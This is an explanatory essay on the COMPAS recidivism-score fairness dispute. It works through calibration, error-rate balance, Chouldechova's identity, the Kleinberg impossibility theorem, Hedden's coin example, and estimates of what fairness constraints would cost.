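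The core of the rejoinder is a test borrowed from educational and psychological testing. There, a gap in average scores is not enough to show bias. A test is biased if the same score goes with different outcomes in different groups. Applied to COMPAS, the test is a logistic regression, where p is the probability of rearrest:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × decile + c (if Black) + d × decile (if Black)

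If c is zero, Black and white defendants start from the same level of risk. If d is also zero, each extra decile adds the same amount of risk for both groups, and the score is calibrated, at least as far as a curve of this shape can show.

Flores and colleagues added terms for age and sex, and fitted the model to the 5,278 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's regression sample. Without the score, the odds of rearrest for Black defendants were 1.45 times those of white defendants of the same age and sex. Adding the decile score reduced the ratio to 1.09, which was no longer statistically significant. The interaction between race and decile was also not significant, with an odds ratio of 0.99. The odds of rearrest rose 30% with each additional decile. They concluded that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of rearrest for both groups.

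The rearrest rates by label show how rough "roughly" is:

| | Any rearrest, white | Any rearrest, Black | Violent rearrest, white | Violent rearrest, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% | 9% | 13% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% | 22% | 27% |
| High | 73% | 75% | 38% | 47% |
| All | 39% | 52% | 12% | 21% |
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The case is weaker for the violent score. With the decile in the model, the odds ratio for Black defendants was 1.24, which was not significant, but violent rearrests are rare, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference. The sample size is also puzzling, because Flores and colleagues report 3,967 Black and white defendants, while ProPublica's counts for its violent regression file add up to only 3,377.

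### Does a score mean the same for both groups?

Several researchers checked the general score's calibration at each decile. In the *Washington Post* article *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) found that 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 were rearrested. The two groups' rates were also close at the other nine scores, and they rose from 22% at a score of 1 to 81% at a score of 10. Using data on 6,150 defendants, Chouldechova also found that COMPAS is approximately calibrated, and that it satisfies predictive parity at cutoffs of 5 and above.

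Northpointe's claim of predictive parity holds only approximately. The claim also covers the low-risk label, and in Northpointe's own tables the negative predictive value is 0.65 for Black defendants and 0.71 for white defendants. The white figure is 1.09 times the Black one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.15, which excludes the ratio of 1 that equality would give. Northpointe did not test whether its gaps were larger than chance would produce. Hamilton did, on the 5,278-person sample, and found significant differences in both predictive values. In the larger sample behind the 37% and 41%, the gap in positive predictive value is borderline, with a p-value of about 0.05.

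Some of these gaps would appear even if every decile were perfectly calibrated, because white defendants labeled low risk tend to have lower scores than Black defendants with the same label. The label covers scores from 1 to 4, and 43% of white defendants with that label scored 1, compared with 27% of Black defendants. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) isolates this effect by assigning each decile the same rearrest rate for both groups. A classifier that ignored race still had positive predictive values of 66% for white and 68% for Black defendants, and 33% of the white defendants and 36% of the Black defendants it classed as low risk were rearrested.

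The grouping doesn't account for everything. When Hamilton ran the regression without age and sex, the odds ratio for Black defendants at the same decile was a significant 1.14. Her coefficients imply that Black defendants were rearrested two to three percentage points more often than white defendants with the same score. Flores and colleagues got the smaller, insignificant 1.09 because they adjusted for age and sex. Younger people and men are rearrested more often than their scores suggest, so the adjustment removes whatever part of the racial gap comes from that. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also finds a significant gap in positive predictive value, mostly among younger Black men, whose higher-risk labels were right more often than those of white defendants.

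The 1.14 is the relevant figure for an official who sees only a score and a race, and the 1.09 for one who also takes account of age and sex. Either way, the miscalibration by race is small next to the miscalibration by sex. In Flores and colleagues' model, a woman's odds of rearrest were 0.61 times those of a man with the same age, race and decile.

In all of these results, Black defendants were rearrested slightly more often than white defendants with the same score, so the score understated their risk of rearrest. Hamilton called the gap in negative predictive values a disparate impact on Black defendants, but their lower value means that Black defendants labelled low risk were rearrested more often than white defendants with the same label. The label was therefore lenient towards them, which is also how she read her regression.

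The word "calibration" has caused some confusion. Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, used it for comparing the share of a group labelled higher risk with the share rearrested, and concluded that COMPAS was "harsher" for Black defendants. Hamilton used the word the same way. ProPublica had also made this comparison, and found more labels than rearrests among Black defendants and fewer among white defendants. The result depends heavily on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 8, only 27% of Black and 11% of white defendants are labelled higher risk, which is below the rearrest rate for both groups. A tool can be "harsher" in this sense even if a score of 7 means the same risk for everybody, and Miconi himself derived the harshness from roughly equal predictive values and unequal base rates.

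The direction of the miscalibration holds only for rearrest, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues warned may be a biased measure if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. If we accept rearrest as the measure, full calibration would require slightly higher scores for Black defendants. That would put more Black defendants who were never rearrested above the cutoff and widen the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica reported.

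## Why can the scores not pass both tests?

ProPublica and Northpointe could both report correct figures because their tests conflict whenever the groups' base rates differ. If a higher-risk label has the same positive predictive value for Black and white defendants, and Black defendants have the higher base rate, then at least one of the two error rates must differ between the groups. Chouldechova showed this algebraically. At about the same time, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related theorem about the full range of scores. The problem is older than COMPAS. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) reports that researchers who studied educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness and found that they could not all hold at once.

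### The identity behind the error rates

In a group of N people, let p be the base rate, FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV the positive predictive value.

1. The group has pN people with a rearrest. All of them except the false negatives have the higher-risk label, so there are pN × (1 − FNR) true positives.
2. Among people with the label, the ratio of false positives to true positives is (1 − PPV) to PPV. The number of false positives is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
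3. The false positive rate is that number divided by the (1 − p)N people without a rearrest.

N cancels, which leaves Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

ProPublica's counts for the general score, with 5 as the cutoff, give these values:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate p | 0.514 | 0.394 |
| p/(1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 |
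| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| Product of the last three rows | 44.85% | 23.45% |

The products match the published false positive rates because the identity only rearranges the table of counts. It holds for any label and any group, so the match is not evidence for or against COMPAS. The identity is useful for separating the influences on the false positive rate.

If both groups had the PPV of 61% and FNR of 37% that ProPublica published for all defendants together, the false positive rate would still be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The difference in base rates alone makes the rate for Black defendants 1.63 times the rate for white defendants (1.059 / 0.649). The actual ratio is 1.91, because the higher PPV for Black defendants multiplies it by 0.85 and their lower FNR multiplies it by 1.38.

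The base rates account for most of the gap, but the difference in false negative rates also contributes. The identity doesn't require that difference, which comes from using one cutoff for two groups whose scores are spread differently.

A more accurate label would shrink the gap between the false positive rates without changing their ratio. With a PPV of 90% and the same FNR of 37%, the rates would be 7% and 4.5%. The gap closes only if the label has no false positives, or if nobody with a later rearrest gets the label.

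Comparing people with similar records doesn't remove the gap either. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Chouldechova found that the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.72 times as high.

### What has to give way

When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect label can match on two of the three quantities, but by the identity the third must then differ. The table shows white defendants' actual Broward figures and what Black defendants' figures would have to be for two of the quantities to match.

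| | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants, actual | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| Black defendants, actual | 45% | 28% | 63% |
| Black defendants, if PPV and FPR match | 23% | 68% | 59% |
| Black defendants, if PPV and FNR match | 38% | 48% | 59% |
| Black defendants, if FPR and FNR match | 23% | 48% | 70% |

Chouldechova was doubtful about keeping PPV equal and matching only one of the error rates. Her reason comes from a simple sentencing model in which everyone labeled higher-risk gets the longest sentence in a range and everyone else gets the shortest. Among people without a rearrest, the racial difference in average sentence is then the width of the range multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. Among people with a rearrest, the width is multiplied by the difference in false negative rates instead.

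If the range is 12 months, then at the actual Broward rates Black defendants without a rearrest serve 2.6 months more on average than white ones. Matching PPV and FPR would remove that difference, but Black defendants with a rearrest would go from serving 2.4 months more than white ones to serving 2.4 months less. She thought that letting PPV differ might be better, at least in some cases.

### The theorem about whole scores

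The identity applies to a label made with one cutoff. In the first version of her paper, posted in October 2016, Chouldechova wrote that a calibrated score automatically has equal PPVs. She corrected this in the 2017 version, because a calibrated score can have unequal PPVs. So the identity alone doesn't show whether a calibrated score can have equal error rates across groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues answered that question for scores that are probabilities, such as 0.3 for a 30% chance of rearrest. They set three conditions:

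- **Calibration within groups.** In each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have a rearrest, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People without a rearrest have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People with a rearrest have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions are versions of error-rate balance that don't need a cutoff. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

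The proof starts with calibration. If 100 people have a score of 0.3, then 30 of them have a rearrest, and their scores also add up to 30. The same is true at every score, so the scores of a whole group add up to its number of rearrests. Let x be the average score of people without a rearrest and y the average score of people with one. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives

(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

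The balance conditions require x and y to be the same for both groups. If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs too, so both groups' equations can hold only if 1 − y is zero. Then y is 1 and x is 0, so everyone who will be rearrested gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0.

Suppose the average score of people who were rearrested is 0.60 in both groups. At the Broward base rates, calibrated scores must then average 0.42 for Black people who were not rearrested and 0.26 for white people who were not.

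When the groups have equal base rates, giving everybody the base rate as their score meets all three conditions, but that score doesn't distinguish between people. A more informative score that meets the conditions may or may not exist. Any score that meets them will be less accurate than the most accurate score, unless the most accurate score meets them too. If people with identical answers must also get identical scores, finding out whether an informative score exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

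The proof applies to any scores, however they are produced, including a judge's own estimates and those from a formula that takes race as an input. Replacing COMPAS with another tool would therefore not avoid the conflict as long as the base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

A decile score is not a probability, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but Smola and Smola extended the result to such scores. They required only that each score go with the same rearrest rate in both groups, which is what calibration meant in the COMPAS dispute, and that people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in both groups. When base rates differ, both conditions can hold only if every score goes with a rearrest rate of either 0% or 100%. In Broward County the rates ranged from 22% to 81%.

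They also considered a third requirement, that the overall distribution of scores be the same in both groups. When base rates differ, this can't hold together with calibration, and it can hold together with equal error rates only if the score is unrelated to rearrest.

### When nearly equal is good enough

An agency might accept small differences, so it matters whether the conflict survives a tolerance. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that it does in principle. If a score meets their conditions to within a proportion ε, then either the base rates are within f(ε) of each other, or people with a rearrest average at least 1 − f(ε), where

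f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

For a tolerance of 1%, f(ε) is 0.105. The Broward base rates differ by more than that (0.121), so people who were rearrested would need an average score of almost 0.9. COMPAS cannot reach that, because even its top decile has a rearrest rate of about 0.8. For a tolerance of 5%, f(ε) is 0.318, so the Broward base rates count as approximately equal and the theorem places no limit on the score.

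The bound is loose, but the equation for x and y gives a sharper answer. Suppose calibration is exact and each average score can differ between the groups by up to five percentage points. With the Broward base rates, white defendants with a rearrest would then need an average score of at least 0.75, and Black defendants with a rearrest at least 0.80. The actual averages are far lower, since the scores only run from 0.22 to 0.81.

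Yes-or-no labels can come close to passing both tests more easily than scores can. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value that are arithmetically possible for two groups. When each measure had to be exactly equal across the groups, they found combinations only where the base rates were also equal. When each measure could differ by up to five percentage points, they found many combinations wherever the base rates were less than 20 points apart, as they are in Broward County.

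Under the identity, one such combination there keeps white defendants' actual figures and gives Black defendants an FPR of 28%, an FNR of 52% and a PPV of 64%. Every gap is just under five points. But the three measures leave out how often a low-risk label is wrong. Among defendants labeled low-risk, 44% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants would be rearrested. The labels would also be less accurate for Black defendants than the score allows, because raising their cutoff to 7 gives them a lower FPR and a lower FNR.

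Bell and colleagues found that the three measures are easier to reconcile when an agency selects fewer people and the PPV is higher, so raising the cutoff should help. At a cutoff of 8, however, COMPAS misses most of the people who are later rearrested.

Bell and colleagues also tested five real datasets, none of them COMPAS. On a Ukrainian mathematics exam, where the outcome rates for rural and urban students were 40% and 28%, they could meet their limits when selecting anywhere from 5% to 90% of the students. On a German exam with rates of 27% and 9%, they found no selection size that worked. The researchers used the known outcomes to search for selections that met the limits, but an agency has to choose people before it knows their outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that suitable selections exist, but not whether any model could find them.

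### Separate cutoffs for Black and white defendants

Using a different cutoff for each group can equalize the error rates of the existing scores. Northpointe's reply to ProPublica included tables of the error rates at every cutoff, which show the effect of changing the cutoff. The last row below follows from the other figures and the base rates.

| | White, cutoff 5 | Black, cutoff 5 | Black, cutoff 7 |
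|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| True positive rate (1 − FNR) | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Rearrested, among people labelled low risk | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

With a cutoff of 5 for white defendants and 7 for Black defendants, the error rates are almost equal, which would largely resolve ProPublica's complaint. The share of Black defendants labeled higher-risk also falls from 59% to about 38%, close to the 35% of white defendants with that label.

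Northpointe's test now fails by a wide margin. The gap in PPV grows from 4 points to 10, and the gap in reoffending rates among people labelled low risk grows from 6 points to 12. An official who sees only the label would underestimate the risk of Black defendants relative to white defendants, whether the label is high or low risk.

The rule also labels a white defendant with a 5 or a 6 higher risk and a Black defendant with the same score low risk, although Black defendants are rearrested at least as often as white defendants with the same score. In ProPublica's regression sample, 641 of the 3,175 Black defendants had one of those two scores. An official would need to know a defendant's race to apply the label.

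In ProPublica's error tables, the higher cutoff would spare about 350 Black defendants a false higher-risk label, but it would also label as low-risk about 400 more Black defendants who were later rearrested. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what the label leads to and how bad each mistake is. An agency could instead lower the cutoff for white defendants, which would bring the rates together by giving more white defendants a false higher-risk label.

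Fixed cutoffs on a ten-point scale can't match the groups' error rates exactly, but randomised cutoffs can. If chance decides which of two neighbouring cutoffs applies to each person, the group's error rates fall between those of the two cutoffs. Smola and Smola tested separate randomised cutoffs for each group on three datasets, including COMPAS, with risk estimates from their own models. Matching the error rates exactly caused a loss only in the group whose outcomes were easier to predict, because the rule had to use less of the available information there.

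Agencies can also adjust decisions to meet the vendor's test. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* describes a method that uses calibrated scores to make each label's predictive value equal across groups. If the scores are imperfectly calibrated, the remaining gap in each predictive value is at most twice the largest calibration error. When the predictive values are equal, groups with different base rates must have different error rates.

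### What the proofs leave open

The base rate here is the share of a group with a recorded rearrest. Arrests may not measure offending equally well in both groups, but the algebra holds whether or not they do. A conflict between the tests is therefore not evidence that Black and white defendants offend at different rates.

The tests still conflict after correcting ProPublica's known mistake about the follow-up period. With Barenstein's corrected predictive values and almost unchanged error rates, the identity gives base rates of about 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. Both are lower than before, but they are still far enough apart to make the tests incompatible.

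The proofs also don't settle the moral question of which test to prefer. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation about how to resolve such conflicts.

The 21-point gap in false positive rates in Broward County depends on the accuracy of the scores and on the decision to use the same cutoff for everyone, so unequal base rates do not make a gap that large inevitable. Raising the cutoff for Black defendants to 7 narrows it to about two points but widens the gap in predictive values.

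## Which test shows whether the scores are unfair?

No single test shows whether the scores are unfair. Calibration is the better check on the scores themselves, because it shows whether a given score means the same likelihood of rearrest for Black and white defendants. Error rates show who is harmed when officials act on the scores and make mistakes. A tool like COMPAS cannot pass both tests while the groups' rearrest rates differ, so anyone who prefers one needs a moral argument for it. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) attributes part of the rancour over COMPAS to a lack of clarity about how people were assessing fairness.

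### The case for equal error rates

ProPublica's test rests on the principle that if a county accepts some false positives (high scores for people who do not go on to reoffend) for the sake of public safety, it should not make one racial group bear more of them. A high score makes a court less inclined to grant bail or parole and more inclined to impose a long sentence, so *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* describes a false positive as bad for the offender and a false negative as good. Jailing someone who would not have reoffended protects nobody. In Broward County, the false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones.

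Another reason for the test is that equal conduct should get equal treatment. Two people who go two years without an arrest have behaved alike, as far as the records show, so race should not affect how likely they were to get the label. The philosopher Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) sets out this motivation before rejecting the test.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. The idea, as Hedden explains it, is that a tool should give the two kinds of mistake the same relative weight for every group. In Broward County, the ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants (44.9% / 28.0%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23.5% / 47.7%). The label's mistakes were mainly false alarms among Black defendants and mainly missed rearrests among white defendants.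 Hellman treats an unequal ratio as possible evidence of unfairness, not proof.

The best reply is that the county weighed mistakes the same way for each group because it used the same cutoff for everyone, and the groups' scores were spread differently. The people in each group who were not rearrested also differed in risk beforehand. If more of the Black defendants among them had long records and other signs of risk, more of them would be labeled high risk even if officials treated any two people with the same risk identically.

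### Why error rates depend on everyone in the group

Suppose we know each person's risk of rearrest, r. Someone with a risk of 0.3 has a 0.7 chance of no rearrest, so we can calculate the false positive rate to expect from any cutoff:

false positive rate = (sum of 1 − r over people at or above the cutoff) / (sum of 1 − r over everyone in the group)

The denominator of the false positive rate includes people far below the cutoff, whose labels are never in doubt. In the invented group of 100 people from the start, 20 of the 60 people without a rearrest had a higher-risk label, a rate of 33%. If the police also arrested 100 other people from this group for trivial matters, each with a 5% risk of rearrest, all of them would get a low-risk label and 95 would have no rearrest. The false positive rate would fall to 20 / 155, or 13%, and the tool would look fairer to the group, although none of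 the original 100 people would get a different label.

The rate averages over everybody, but a decision-maker's standard shows only in how they treat people close to the cutoff. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) demonstrated it in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, using the Broward data and their own estimates of the risk of violent rearrest. A single cutoff that detained the riskiest 30% of defendants detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no later violent rearrest, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

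A single cutoff can give two groups different false positive rates even when their base rates are equal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two populations with the same average risk, one of which had more people at the high end. Using the same cutoff for both gave that population the higher false positive rate. They point out that an algorithm's cutoff is visible, unlike a judge's private standard, so critics can check it directly instead of inferring it from error rates.

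Using the same cutoff for everyone only helps if the risk estimates are right. If they overstate the risk of Black defendants, the cutoff is a stricter standard for them, and checking that everyone faces the same cutoff would not reveal this.

### Hedden's coins

Hedden makes a more general objection to error-rate balance. He describes a prediction method that he considers perfectly fair, then checks which fairness tests it fails. If a perfectly fair method can fail a test, then a method can be fair without passing it.

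Each person receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. To predict whose coin will land heads, the method uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

1. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with 0.6 and 10 with 0.4.
2. Assume that the coins land exactly in proportion to their labels. In room A, 9 of the 12 and 1 of the 8 get heads. In room B, 6 of the first 10 and 4 of the other 10 do. Each room has 10 heads among 20 people, so the base rates are equal.
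3. The method predicts heads for the 12 people with 0.75 coins in room A and the 10 people with 0.6 coins in room B.
4. In room A, it is wrong about 3 of the 10 people who got tails and 1 of the 10 who got heads. In room B, it is wrong about 4 of each.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
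| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% |
| Average score of people who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who got tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |

The method ignores which room people are in and uses the best possible information, yet it fails ten of the eleven tests that Hedden considers. It passes only calibration, because each score matches how often people with that score get heads, such as 75% of the time for a score of 0.75. Room A has lower error rates because its coins are further from 0.5, which makes their flips easier to predict.

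The example also weakens the vendor's defense of COMPAS. The positive predictive values are 75% and 60%, so the method fails predictive parity, which Northpointe had offered as evidence that COMPAS was fair. The example does not undermine the stricter, score-by-score comparison that Flores and colleagues made.

Hedden defends calibration by considering what a score is evidence of. Suppose 55% of white defendants and 70% of Black defendants who scored 7 were later rearrested. A judge would need to know a defendant's race to interpret a 7 correctly, and would misjudge one group by ignoring race. Hedden suggests that fairness may require only calibration, meaning that each score corresponds to the same rearrest rate in every group. Robert Long, another philosopher, also denies that unequal false positive rates amount to unfairness.

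Hedden accepts the objection that race is unlike a room. His rooms have no history of oppression and do not affect which coin anyone holds, whereas race affects both the lives people lead and the answers they give on a questionnaire. He says that one counterexample, however artificial, is enough to show that passing a test is not necessary for fairness. To show that his argument does not depend on coins, he also imagines randomly assigning real people with calibrated risk scores to the two rooms.

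But the Broward gap is suspicious because the groups were not randomly assigned. If the county had randomly divided its thousands of defendants between two rooms, the error rates in the two rooms would have been nearly the same. A gap of 21 percentage points between racial groups needs an explanation, though the explanation may be benign. Hedden agrees that failing a test can be evidence of unfairness, and that the strength of the evidence depends on the base rates and on how many cases in each group are clear-cut.

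*People Are Not Coins*, a published reply to Hedden, argues that his reasoning does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today, and that some of the tests he rejects might be necessary for them, according to its authors' summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The label on a coin in Hedden's example gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, whereas a COMPAS score reflects how other people with similar answers behaved, so it depends on which questions Northpointe chose to ask. Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates do not prove unfairness, but it cannot show that the questions were fair.

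### What calibration can miss

A calibrated score can still be used to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant and announces a neutral rule that anyone with a risk above 30% will be detained. In both groups, 20% of people reoffend. The official uses prior arrests and other information to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores that information for white defendants and scores them all at 20%, so the rule detains only Black defendants.

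Every score is accurate on average. If 40% of Black defendants are in the 10% category, 40% in the 20% category and 20% in the 40% category, their average risk is the required 20%. The rule detains a fifth of Black defendants and no white ones. Lenders did something similar in redlining. They judged applicants only by neighbourhood and so refused loans to creditworthy minority applicants.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that any organisation had ignored information on purpose, but carelessness could have the same effect. Their model, which did not use race, predicted violent rearrest slightly better than the COMPAS violent score (AUC 0.75 against 0.73). Sharad Goel, one of the researchers, wrote in the abstract of a talk, *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, that calibration "provides little guarantee that decisions are equitable".

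Whether a score seems to mean the same thing for everyone also depends on which groups researchers compare. In Broward County, COMPAS is close to calibrated by race but not by sex, so a Black woman's score of 7 is about right for Black defendants as a group but too high for women. Requiring calibration for every group a person belongs to would lead to ever narrower groups and, in the end, require perfect prediction.

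Calibration can also conflict with ignoring group membership. Hedden changes his example so that the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 0.3 chance. The only way to calibrate the scores is to use the room. Here he is inclined to give up the rule against using group membership. In Broward County, using race to improve calibration would slightly raise Black defendants' scores.

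### What would equal error rates cost?

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how much public safety a county would give up to meet various fairness requirements. Their measure of a rule's value is

value = average of d × (p − c)

where d is 1 if the rule detains a person and 0 if it releases them, p is the person's risk of committing a violent crime if released, and c is the cost of detaining someone, measured in violent crimes prevented. Detaining a person adds value only if p is greater than c. The best rule therefore uses one cutoff, c, for everybody.

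They proved that the best rule with equal false positive rates also uses cutoffs, but normally a different one for each race. Within a group, any other kind of rule releases some people who are riskier than some of those it detains. Detaining the riskier people instead can keep the false positive rate the same while detaining more people who would commit a violent crime.

They then applied this to the Broward data:

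- **People:** 3,377 Black and white defendants with either a violent rearrest within two years or at least two years outside a correctional facility without one.
- **Risk estimates:** a new model trained on every available feature except race.
- **Detention rate:** 30%, the share that COMPAS had classed as medium or high risk.
- **Procedure:** 100 random splits of the data, with 70% for training the model and finding the cutoffs and 30% for measuring the results.

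| Requirement | Detained people whom the single cutoff would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

If the county detained 300 of 1,000 defendants with equal false positive rates, as in the middle row, about 42 of the 300 would be people whom the single cutoff would release, and 42 riskier people would go free in their place. For every 100 violent crimes committed by people released under the single cutoff, there would be about 107 under equal false positive rates.

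These figures depend on several assumptions. The researchers count a violent rearrest as a violent crime, and they leave out long-term effects. They treat all violent crimes as equally bad and all detentions as equally harmful, although jailing a sole parent does more harm than jailing someone without children. They also hold the number of detained people fixed, so the requirement can only change who is in jail. The 7% therefore does not apply to a county that raises the cutoff for Black defendants alone, which would have more crime but fewer people in jail.

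The estimate covers only half of ProPublica's complaint, because it leaves out the requirement of equal false negative rates. The published figures are averages without a range, and each split tested the rules on only about 1,000 people. They are good evidence that requiring equal false positive rates would do some harm under these assumptions, but weaker evidence that the harm is 7% rather than, say, 4% or 10%.

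### Is the cost overstated?

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) dispute the use of rearrest to test the scores. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, especially a violent one, but the data only show who gets arrested. They think COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending, because the police arrest Black people more readily. A fairness requirement that makes predictions of rearrest less accurate could therefore make predictions of crime more accurate.

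Suppose that the police are 1.2 times as likely to arrest a Black offender as a white one for the same crime. A white defendant with a 30% risk of rearrest and a Black defendant with a 36% risk are then equally likely to reoffend. A single cutoff at 30% would hold Black defendants to a stricter standard, and separate cutoffs of 30% for white defendants and 36% for Black defendants would protect the public better.

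Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tested the effects of fairness requirements by training prediction models without a requirement, then with one added, and comparing the labels with recorded rearrests. One requirement was equal shares of low-risk labels, and the other was equal error rates. The totals below are sums of their counts for the 1,244 people in the test data, 441 of whom were rearrested.

| | Ordinary model | Equal label shares | Ordinary model | Equal error rates |
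|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk | 300 | 23 | 431 | 219 |
| False alarms | 90 | 3 | 141 | 39 |
| Missed rearrests | 231 | 421 | 151 | 261 |
| Correct labels | 74% | 66% | 77% | 76% |

The model with equal label shares gets them by labelling almost everyone low risk. It identifies only 20 of the 441 people who were rearrested, and its accuracy is barely above the 65% that comes from predicting no rearrests. This would be the right correction for biased arrests only if nearly all of the rearrests were misleading.

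The error-rate results better support Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's argument. Overall accuracy hardly changes, and false alarms fall by almost three quarters. But missed rearrests rise by 110, and the error rates are still unequal. The model misses 51% of rearrests among Black defendants and 72% among everyone else.

Neither comparison tests the 2017 estimate directly. Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept the number of detained people the same, while these models label far fewer people as higher risk. That would reduce false alarms and increase missed rearrests even without a fairness requirement. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also count any rearrest and do not estimate violent crime. They say a fairness requirement does not reduce safety if it corrects the predictions by no more than the bias in the arrest data, but acknowledge that it could correct too much.

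The disagreement therefore depends on how biased arrests for violent crime are. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite research in which the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences matched victims' reports. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research that finds bias in arrests for violent offences too, but some of their clearest figures are about drugs. Black people make up 29% of drug arrests and an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's objection is stronger against the general COMPAS score, which predicts misdemeanours as well as felonies, than against a cost estimate that counts only violent rearrests.

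They also argue that many equally accurate models usually exist for the same problem, so a developer can look for one with a smaller racial gap. This is a sensible requirement for a vendor, and it would weaken any estimate of what is lost by narrowing the gap that relies on one model. However, both of their own constrained models miss more rearrests than the ordinary ones.

### Does race itself change the score?

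Some researchers use a causal test instead of error rates or calibration. They ask whether the same person would have received a different score if their race had been different. COMPAS does not use race, so race can affect the score only through the answers and records that it does use.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai analyzed 60,789 COMPAS records with three methods and report that being Black raises the risk score by 12% to 19%, other things being equal. The first method weights people so that the Black and non-Black groups have similar characteristics. The second compares pairs of similar people from the two groups. The third, a causal forest, uses many decision trees to sort people into sets of similar people and compares scores within each set.

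They say that they controlled for criminal history, but their list of variables has no count of prior arrests. It includes sex, year of birth, marital status, custody status and the agency that did the assessment. Black defendants in Broward County were more likely to have prior arrests, which raise the score, so some of the 12% to 19% may reflect longer records. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that race affects the scores of people with the same record.

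Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also report that prediction models amplify the bias. In the COMPAS data, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score. In the predictions of a model trained on those data, they were 2.66 times as likely. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call the data COMPAS's training data, but ProPublica's file contains scores that COMPAS had already produced. The result therefore shows that a second model imitating COMPAS amplified the disparity in its scores, but not whether COMPAS amplified bias in its own training data.

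Forcing a model to make a yes-or-no prediction can cause such an increase. If 60% of one group and 40% of another have a high score, and the model knows only each person's group, its best guess is "high" for everyone in the first group and "low" for everyone in the second. The gap between the groups grows from 20 percentage points in the actual scores to 100 in the predictions.

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, avoid claiming a single exact answer. Several causal stories can fit the same data, so they calculate a range of effects consistent with the data and a causal diagram. They separate three routes by which race and the score can be linked:

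- a *direct effect*, from race to the score
- an *indirect effect*, through something that race influences, such as a criminal record
- a *spurious effect*, through something that influences both or is linked to both, such as place of birth

They simplified each variable to two values, such as Black or not, more than two prior offences or not, and a score above 5 or not. They used a search algorithm to find causal diagrams that fit the statistical patterns, and ruled out implausible links, such as a criminal record causing someone's race. They then drew 4,000 samples from the unknown parts of the model and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

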